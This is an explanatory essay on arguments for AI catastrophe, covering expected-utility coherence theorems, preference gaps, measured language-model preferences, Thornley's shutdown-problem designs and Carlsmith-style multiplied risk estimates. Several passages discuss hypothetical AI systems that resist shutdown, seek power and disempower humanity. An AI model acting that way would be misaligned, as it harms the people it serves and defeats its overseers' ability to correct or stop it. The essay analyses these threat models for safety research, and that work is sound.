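- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. So no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it in return for a small gain.

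An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + p₃u(x₃) + …

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on.

We derive an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose it prefers Rome to Lisbon, and Lisbon to staying at home. We can set the utility of Rome to 1 and of home to 0. We then look for the gamble between Rome and home that the agent likes as much as a certain trip to Lisbon. If that gamble has a 70% chance of Rome, the utility of Lisbon is 0.7. We can now predict a choice we haven't observed. A 50% chance of Lisbon, with home otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.35, while a 40% chance of Rome, with home otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.40, so the agent will take the chance of Rome.

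The theorem doesn't specify how the agent makes its choices. Physicists can often describe a ray of light as taking the quickest path between two points, although the ray doesn't compare routes. Similarly, an agent's choices could fit a utility function even if it followed habits or looked up its answers in a table. The function summarises the agent's preferences and needn't exist inside the agent.

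### From avoiding exploitation to unlimited goals

The argument from the theorem to AI risk has four steps:

1. A very capable AI system won't let anyone exploit it.
2. Anyone could exploit an agent that violates one of the axioms.
3. So a very capable system satisfies the axioms, and we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
4. So it pursues some goal in the world without limit.

Instrumental convergence then supplies the danger, since such a system would want resources and would resist shutdown.

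Step 2 relies on money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers a red car to a blue one, a blue car to a green one, and a green car to a red one, and will pay $1 to swap any car for one it prefers. It starts with the red car and pays a dealer $1 to swap it for the green one, another $1 to swap that for the blue one, and a third to get the red one back. It now has the car it started with and $3 less, and after a hundred rounds it will have lost $300.

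This agent violates transitivity and considers each offer without looking ahead. Philosophers have also designed money pumps for agents that know every offer in advance. The most thorough collection is Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, which has a pump for each axiom.

The car buyer's circular preferences harm it only if someone operates the money pump by offering those three trades, so a capable system might not bother to correct them. Step 1 is therefore most plausible for flaws that other people could find and profit from.

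The words "without limit" in step 4 also go beyond the theorem. A utility function could assign 1 to every future in which tea is ready by four o'clock and 0 to all others. An agent with this function gains nothing from a second cup. It might still go to great lengths to raise the chance of tea from 99% to 99.9%, but the axioms also allow a function that gives the resulting damage enough weight that the agent wouldn't.

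### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the results cited in support of step 2 and finds that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closer, because it shows that a policy avoids being worse than some alternative only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

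Readers could dispute the wording of Thornley's title, since these are all real theorems about some kind of consistency. His important point is that step 2 depends on money-pump arguments, which require assumptions about how the agent chooses.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots that each contain $10, adding a dollar to one pot makes it prefer that pot. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still have no preference if a dollar came with the egg. He calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out. Forcing the person to choose wouldn't close the gap, because they could pick one arbitrarily.

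Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to make it exploitable. Call the egg A and the album B, and suppose the agent prefers A plus $1 to A alone but can't rank B against either. It starts with A plus $1 and knows that someone will offer it two trades. The first is to swap A plus $1 for B, and the agent accepts because it has no preference against the trade. The second is to swap B for A, and it accepts for the same reason. It ends up with A alone, having lost a dollar.

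The car buyer would have gone against its preferences by refusing any of the trades, but this agent could refuse either one without doing so. Thornley therefore suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An agent that gave up A plus $1 for B will then keep B and lose nothing.

Thornley proves that this policy never forces the agent to take an option it likes less than another available option, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences and can foresee both the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, and that it prefers Y to Z. The policy could push it towards Z only by ruling out Y, which would mean that it prefers X to Y. By transitivity, it would then prefer X to Z as well. But an agent that foresaw being left with two options it liked less than X would have taken X when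 it had the chance.

The policy makes an agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that has always owned the album may swap it for the egg, while one that gave up the egg plus $1 to get the album must refuse the same swap. This may look odd, but nobody can exploit it to make money. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences may avoid those pumps too. Adam Bales also examines the argument from exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) and concludes that it fails, although he thinks the way it fails can teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

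John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them even if nobody can exploit it. They treat the agent as a committee whose members must all approve a trade. Suppose the committee has two members and is equally likely to be offered either of two trades. One is worth 3 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other is the reverse. One member will veto whichever trade is offered, so the committee gains nothing. If the members agree beforehand to accept either trade, each can expect to gain (3 − 1)/2, or 1. The agent then behaves as if it could rank options that it couldn't rank before.

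Thornley's essay already contained part of an answer. His policy protects the agent without changing any of its preferences, so the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to complete them. Wentworth and Lorell's agent would instead complete its preferences so that its members gain from cooperation. They can gain only if each member gets something in return for its concessions and all of them can commit to the deal. Whether an agent would complete its preferences therefore depends on what its gaps are about, because some gaps leave the members with nothing to trade.

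Training is another reason to expect consistency. If developers reward systems for results, one that trades in circles will receive less reward than one that doesn't, so training will tend to remove this behaviour. This is a better argument for step 3 than any of the theorems, but it applies only to inconsistencies that reduce the system's reward.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Even if step 3 is correct, step 4 doesn't follow from it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, asks us to imagine a robot that constantly twitches. We can define a utility function U(h, a), where h is everything that has happened so far and a is the next action:

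U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot always twitches, and its utility function assigns 1 to each step at which it twitches and less to any step at which it does something else. The robot maximises expected utility, although it isn't trying to achieve anything. The same construction works for any other behaviour, such as always picking the action whose name starts with "A".

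This works because the utilities apply to whole histories. The car buyer looked foolish because we counted the red car at the end as the same outcome as the red car at the start. As histories, owning the red car after three swaps and never having parted with it are different outcomes. The buyer might like histories with many swaps, in which case it spent its $3 on something it wanted.

If outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, the axioms of expected utility theory rule out a good deal of behaviour, but we have no reason to assume that an AI system cares only about such states. People also care about the past, such as whether someone kept a promise, which the present state may not show. If outcomes are whole histories, every observed behaviour fits some utility function, so we can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

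The model of an agent as a maximiser of expected utility gives a prediction only if we restrict the utilities. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) does this by considering a world without chance and an agent that cares only about the state at a final time. An agent's choices can conflict with these assumptions. For example, if it ends its journey in Lisbon when it could have reached Rome, and on another occasion ends in Rome when it could have reached Lisbon, no strict ranking of final states fits both choices. But applying the result to a real system requires assuming that the system cares about final states.

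Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that Shah's point is incomplete because a system that already cares about outcomes, but inconsistently, will become more goal-directed as it removes conflicts between its preferences. She uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, so the claim is about the direction in which systems are likely to change. The argument seems right for systems that start out caring about outcomes, but it gives no reason to expect the twitching robot to change.

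Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. He also expects that a system with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. But these are claims about what people build, and they need separate evidence. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes the disagreement. Joe Carlsmith thinks that goals help a system carry out complex tasks, so developers may build them in or training may produce them unprompted. Eric Drexler thinks that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.

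### The measured preferences of language models

Researchers can test whether an existing system's choices fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and gave pairs of them to 23 language models. Each model had to pick the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

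They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, then the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

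This fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the car buyer's, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random between each pair. Shah's objection doesn't apply here either, because the options were fixed descriptions of the world and the models' preferences among them could have formed cycles.

The largest models also valued gambles at close to the average of their possible results, as the theorem requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that some of these values are alarming. For example, they calculated that GPT-4o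 would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The experiment is weaker evidence for completeness, because a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a gap. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers that held up under different wordings as a sign of completeness, but a person forced to choose between the egg and the album might always pick the egg out of habit. To detect a gap, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and check whether this changed the choice, as Thornley did with the extra dollar.

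In later studies, how stable such preferences appeared depended on what the researchers varied. *EconEvals* (2025) tested how patient six language models were about money, using 36 versions of the prompt with different human names. The choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in scores, and the version of the prompt had no significant effect, though changing a name is a very small change.

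*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether models' preferences change with the task they are doing. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Each model made 122,500 choices. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but that figure mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as saving a life versus going into debt. Of the individual outcomes, 60.8% changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

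The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed much more between contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions in the news article, the Reddit post or the version with no task. If GPT-4o's rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life moved by a similar factor, it would still show a bias, but the number ten would mean very little. Trhlik and colleagues also found that questions without a task, which earlier studies had treated as neutral, gave some of the most unusual rankings. They couldn't tell whether a new context changed a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted.

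A stable ranking might also have no influence on how a model acts. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the preferences of seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without being told which outcome the sponsor would fund.

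The entries written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because entries written after an explicit appeal for effort beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. The sponsor's plans did sometimes affect their work, since entries written for a generally harmful prize won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated prize. So a model's ranking of outcomes doesn't seem to work as an incentive in these tasks. The experiment doesn't show that the ranking is irrelevant when a model chooses between actions, which is what matters to someone worried about autonomous agents.

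Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a stricter test on a related question. They gave six models a description of a person and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model answers that the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also answer that the person would be indifferent between them if the first cost $50 more than the second. The models' answers were often far from consistent in this way, and averaging repeated answers didn't remove the discrepancy. The test measured the models' judgements about a user's preferences, so it isn't direct evidence of the models' own preferences. It also assumed that a dollar is always worth the same to the person.

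Together, the studies support a modest version of step 3 but don't establish step 4. When large language models compare very different outcomes, a ranking represents their choices fairly well. The theorem also requires the distances between utilities to be stable, because they determine which gambles an agent will accept, but the evidence for that stability is much weaker.

### Preferences for an agent that accepts shutdown

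Thornley has also used the axioms to design a safer agent. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proved that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their own shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. The theorem helps engineers because it implies that a safe agent must violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley proposed designing agents that violate completeness.

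His agent has preferences between two futures only if it shuts down at the same time in both. It would rather earn $100 than $90 before a shutdown next year, so it is still useful. But it has a preferential gap between any future in which it shuts down today and any future in which it shuts down next year. If it were merely indifferent between them, an extra dollar in one would give it a reason to influence the shutdown button.

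Suppose an agent will have earned $10 if it shuts down today and $100 if it shuts down in a year, and each is 50% likely. It can spend $1 to reduce the chance of shutdown today to 1%. An agent that maximises expected earnings compares

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55

with

0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 99 = 98.1

and pays the dollar. Thornley's agent compares the results separately for each shutdown time. If it pays, it ends up with $9 instead of $10 in the first case and $99 instead of $100 in the second. Paying is worse in both, so it leaves the button alone.

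This also suggests why Wentworth and Lorell's bargain might not work here. The committee would have one member for each shutdown time, who would care only about how much the agent earns if it shuts down then. Making a late shutdown more likely doesn't increase either member's amount, so neither would gain from a deal to do so.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. An agent's reward depended on the share of available coins it collected before its chosen shutdown time, and shrank each time it repeated a shutdown time within the same series of runs. The best strategy was therefore to collect coins efficiently while varying the shutdown time, and the agents learned to do both.

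The agents' random choices between shutdown times could reflect either indifference or a gap in their preferences. A gap is the better description when one of the times offers more coins, since an indifferent agent would choose the time with more coins. But these agents were very simple, and their reward function cancelled out the advantage of a longer run. Developers who reward an AI system for finishing long tasks would give it a reason to prefer later shutdown, and the grid experiments don't show whether the gap would survive such training.

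## Risk estimates built by multiplying steps

Theorems about idealised agents do not establish how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some researchers estimate that probability by listing the things that would have to happen, judging how likely each one is, and multiplying the probabilities.

The multiplication follows from a basic rule of probability. For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

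Suppose a traveller has to change trains. Her first train has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and when it does, she has a 90% chance of making the connection. The chance that both happen is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The 90% must be based only on days when the first train is on time, because her success rate over all days, including those when she arrived late, would give the wrong answer.

### Carlsmith's six premises

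The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He tried not to rely on the model of AI as a utility maximiser. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, and the deadline is 2070.

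| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
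| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for most of these numbers. He allows a 20% chance that the second step won't hold, because collections of specialised systems might do the work without planning in the relevant sense. At the third step, he expects testing to reveal many faults before deployment, and he thinks only a system with fairly specific incentives would hide them. At the fourth, he expects smaller incidents to serve as warnings, though he is pessimistic about international coordination. At the fifth, he doesn't think systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would necessarily go on to disempower everyone. He admits that he hasn't thought much about the sixth step.

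He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the list. In May 2022 he announced that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps. Faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase, because setting the first step to 100% and leaving the others alone gives a product of only 7.9%, which is still below 10% with the extra point or two. He must also have become more worried about a later step or about scenarios outside the list.

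### How many of the digits mean anything

The exact product of Carlsmith's numbers is 5.1376%. Adding ten percentage points to every step, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, and subtracting ten points from every step gives 1.6%. Few people could tell by introspection whether their probability for the third step is 30%, 40% or 50%, yet errors of that size across all the steps can change the result by a factor of about eight.

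Raising the third step alone from 40% to 45% changes the final estimate from 5.1% to 5.8%, so the second digit is not meaningful. An error of ten percentage points changes the result more when it falls on a less likely step, because ten points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of 80%.

Whether the order of magnitude is more reliable depends on how the errors are related. If each step is typically off by ten percentage points and the errors are independent, they will partly cancel. The product will then typically be off by a factor of about 1.6, which gives a range of roughly 3% to 8%. But a general attitude, such as trust in institutions, could push all six numbers in the same direction, and then 1.6% to 12.7% is the better range. That range excludes 0.01% and 50% but leaves open whether the risk is above 10%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%.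 He also reports that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In 2025, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum published a p(doom) of 2.76%. The writer went through eleven reasons why AI might not cause doom and estimated how likely most of them were to hold. One estimate was an 80% chance that a good future would follow once people had learned to align superintelligence, which the writer said was based only on "vibes". Lowering it to 70% would raise the chance that this reason fails from 20% to 30%, and p(doom) from 2.76% to about 4.1%.

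The writer doesn't claim to have found the right answer. The writer wanted to state every assumption, and invited readers who disagreed to write out their own version. Reporting the result to three significant figures doesn't interfere with that purpose, because it lets readers check the arithmetic. But someone who saw 2.76% without the list of assumptions could easily mistake it for a measurement.

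### Does splitting a claim make it look unlikely?

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage give a probability of under 2%, and Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, uses Silver's forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Yudkowsky, people often estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that the earlier stages have happened. They also forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage. And because they tend to avoid extreme probabilities, a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account and defends the method of multiplying probabilities across stages.

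An example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI system and a disaster, and each has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But suppose the 50% reflects doubt about the developer, who is equally likely to be careless or careful. A careless developer's safeguards each fail 90% of the time, and a careful developer's 10% of the time. The probability that all three fail is then

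0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Multiplication gives the same answer if each probability accounts for the earlier failures. The first safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. Its failure suggests a careless developer, so the second then has an 82% chance of failing, and if both fail, the third has an 89% chance. Using 50% for all three ignores this evidence. Kaufman agrees with Yudkowsky that people find it hard to learn enough from a failure they have only imagined, and he considers this a real drawback of the method.

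Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused Carlsmith of the fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. He suspected that this tendency mostly explained Carlsmith's 5%. Soares's own probabilities for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then gave quick estimates for all six steps and got 69%, so the longer list lowered his result by eight points even though he was on guard against the problem.

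Carlsmith had also tried a list of three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If he had simply put each probability too close to the middle, halving the number of steps from six should have made the total much higher. It did not, which counts a little in his favour, but he already knew the six-step result and concedes that he was used to thinking in terms of those steps.

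Soares also reversed the argument by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. As an illustration, not as his own view, Soares suggested that a cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then 22.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. These numbers look as moderate as Carlsmith's, but they imply a risk fifteen times as high. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three conditions. He's right, but catastrophe might also happen without all six of his premises, so the dispute is about which list leaves out less.

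Carlsmith thinks a longer list of steps is sometimes better. If someone predicts that a sequence of bizarre accidents will happen to you on New Year's Day, straight after you win the lottery, we should split the prediction up because it has many parts. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where its parts are separate. If several steps share a cause, that cause should be a step itself. He also sees no obvious reason why the difficulty of the technical problem should depend on when advanced AI arrives or how well institutions respond.

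Kaufman's defence is more practical. Businesses often predict sales by multiplying the shares of customers who go from each stage of a purchase to the next, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can count the customers at each stage and Carlsmith had no such counts, so the success of these sales models doesn't transfer to his estimate. Kaufman also notes that Yudkowsky gave only two examples of the method failing, one of them Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics would work, and that judging the method would take many more.

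So the objection is a reason to distrust the inputs, but it isn't enough to work out how far to change the final estimate. For that, we'd need to know how strongly the steps are linked, which is part of what people disagree about.

### Other routes to catastrophe

Carlsmith describes his estimate as a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, since some such catastrophes would not meet all his premises. For example, people might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He doubts that these routes account for most of the risk. He also excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as those in which people use AI to do harm.

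In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith treats safety as avoiding one particular catastrophe, when humanity needs to reach a state in which such catastrophes are extremely unlikely. Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the risk leads both him and his readers to estimates that are too low.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding up many routes can inflate a risk estimate, just as multiplying many steps can shrink one. Suppose someone lists ten routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance. The sum is 100%, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten depend on the same unlikely event, it could be as low as 10%. People seldom publish such sums. More often, they call the case for doom "disjunctive",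 meaning that any of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to imagine the total.

### Distributions in place of points

Carlsmith gave each step a single number. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay published under the name Froolow, Alex Bates asked what happens if we account for the uncertainty about each number. Bates has a background in health economics, where analysts do this routinely.

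Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each step in an adapted version of Carlsmith's argument, assuming that someone had built artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as capable as people in all areas. Bates set no deadline and added a step to exclude systems that people had deliberately told to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average estimates for the six steps gave 18.7%. When he asked directly for the overall risk, the average answer was 23.2%.

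Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why we see no aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers, and repeats this many times. Bates treats each product as the risk in a world we might be living in. The risk was below 1% in about a third of these worlds and above 35% in 7.6% of them. His headline risk estimate was 1.6%.

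A simpler version of the calculation has two steps, each with a probability of either 3% or 33%. This gives four equally likely worlds, with risks of 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%. Three of the four have a risk below 1%, because one low step is enough to make the product low. Bates is therefore right that such models produce many low-risk worlds.

To summarise the four worlds in one number, we have to choose an average. The arithmetic mean of the risks is 3.24%. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. In this example, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 1%.

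The arithmetic mean of 3.24% equals 18% × 18%, the product of the two steps' averages. When steps vary independently, the average of their product always equals the product of their averages, so replacing single numbers with distributions doesn't change the arithmetic mean. For Bates's survey, the arithmetic mean is about 9.7% whether we average the simulated worlds or multiply the steps' arithmetic means, so the drop to 1.6% comes entirely from using a different kind of average.

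The same choice explains the 18.7%. Bates got that figure by multiplying averages that were themselves geometric means of odds. Taking this kind of average before multiplying almost doubled the estimate, while taking it afterward cut the estimate by a factor of six.

Readers of the essay disputed whether 1.6% could be the probability of a catastrophe. To see the problem, suppose a game is equally likely to offer a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and a player gains $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise. Over many games, the player would win a quarter of the time and gain an average of $5 a game. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a 9% chance of winning, so a player who relied on it would refuse a profitable bet.

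The headline figure of 1.6% is also inconsistent with Bates's own distribution. If 7.6% of the worlds have a risk above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability.

Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that any single number would hide what matters most. Suppose you buy a house and learn that the chance of a fire is 50% a year if a certain bad electrician wired it, and 1% otherwise. The average of the two is a poor guide to what to do, and it would be better to find out who did the wiring. Similarly, Bates thinks funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

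That advice is good if the distribution describes discoverable facts, but Bates built it from disagreements among respondents. One person might say 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on chance, while another says it because he thinks the problem is either very easy or nearly hopeless. Their answers look identical in the survey, though only his uncertainty would shrink much with research. Many of the simulated worlds also combine one person's optimism about the first step with another's pessimism about the second, so they may represent nobody's view. The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme answers. A single answer of 0% would have made it zero, so Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%.

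The arithmetic mean is the right average for someone who accepts the distribution and wants to know how likely a catastrophe is. The geometric mean of odds is more defensible for combining several people's forecasts of the same event.

### What the Reactor Safety Study found

Dividing a risk into steps can show where people disagree, even when nobody trusts the total. On the three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, Soares's estimate is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their different views on when advanced AI will arrive account for a factor of only 1.3. They also disagree about how likely it is that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy, which accounts for a factor of 2.7. The largest factor, almost 5, comes from their disagreement about whether the dangerous systems would go on to disempower humanity.

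That shows where a debate between Soares and Carlsmith would be most useful, and they did have that debate. Soares thinks an AI system that could do a trillion dollars of damage could probably also kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith replied that if a rogue system killed 50 million people, governments might well impose bans and threaten one another over large computing centres. He suggested looking at how the world reacted to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

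Nuclear engineers had used the same kind of arithmetic before either accident, when there had been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate their rate by counting them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen. The team drew event trees, which start with a mishap such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. It also drew fault trees, which start with the failure of a system and trace it back to the pumps, valves or people that could have caused it. The engineers multiplied probabilities where several things had to fail together and added them where any one failure was enough. Carlsmith's argument is a single path through an event tree.

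The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A chart in the executive summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors with the danger from falling meteorites.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the team had greatly understated their uncertainty. Part of the difficulty was that failures may not be independent, as in the example of the three safeguards. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail together once in a million attempts if the failures are independent, and once in 1,000 if the same fault always disables both. For some cases like this, Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two extremes, which here is about 1 in 32,000, although nothing about how pumps fail makes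 that figure likely to be correct.

The Lewis group still judged fault trees and event trees to be sound methods and wanted the regulator to use them more. It was especially critical of the executive summary, which it considered a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

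The trees also gave estimates of how much each kind of failure contributed to the risk, which "once in 20,000 years" doesn't convey. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in one of the largest pipes, but according to the study, small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more. The Lewis group complained that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this. In March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency supply of water, and part of the core melted. The study had drawn attention to this kind of accident, though one accident can't confirm the study's probabilities.

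### Which inputs can anyone measure for AI?

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts the nuclear industry's method of risk assessment to AI. Assessors trace, step by step, how a system's abilities could lead to harm, and rate the likelihood and severity of each outcome on fixed scales. This helps them notice routes to harm they might have missed and leaves a record for others to criticise. Engineers can test a thousand valves and count how many stick, but the likelihoods in these AI assessments are still judgements, even when test results inform them.

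Researchers have made more progress with risks that resemble existing crimes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a team that included members of the French organisation SaferAI built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divided each attack into stages and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The measured inputs include AI systems' scores on two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, then estimated what those scores implied for real attacks. The results depend heavily on this bridge premise between test scores and real attacks.

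*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, also combines measurements with guesses. Developers pay skilled testers to get round a system's safeguards, then measure how much effort it took. They feed this into a model of how many people would attempt to cause harm and how soon they would give up, both of which are largely guesses.

Carlsmith's premises are harder to measure, but researchers can test parts of some of them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises with related claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test for that knowledge in a laboratory, but they can't test whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about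 the part of the argument that contains this step from damage to disempowerment.

Another approach is to look for earlier events that would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They collected 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk, and estimated how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The events don't have to be necessary steps towards catastrophe, so the method doesn't require a complete list of routes to it. Linking the events to extinction still takes judgement, but people can check whether the events happen.

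## Probabilities from surveys and forecasting tournaments

Carlsmith's estimate is one person's view. Researchers can also ask many people for the probability of an AI catastrophe and publish a figure for the group. That figure depends on whom they ask, what outcome they describe, what form the answers take and how they combine them.

Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 23%, and most of that comes from the person who said 90%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used, gives 6%. If the most worried person switched from 90% to 30%, the median would stay at 5% while the mean would fall to 11%. A newspaper could report any of these averages as "the experts' estimate", even though all five people gave different answers.

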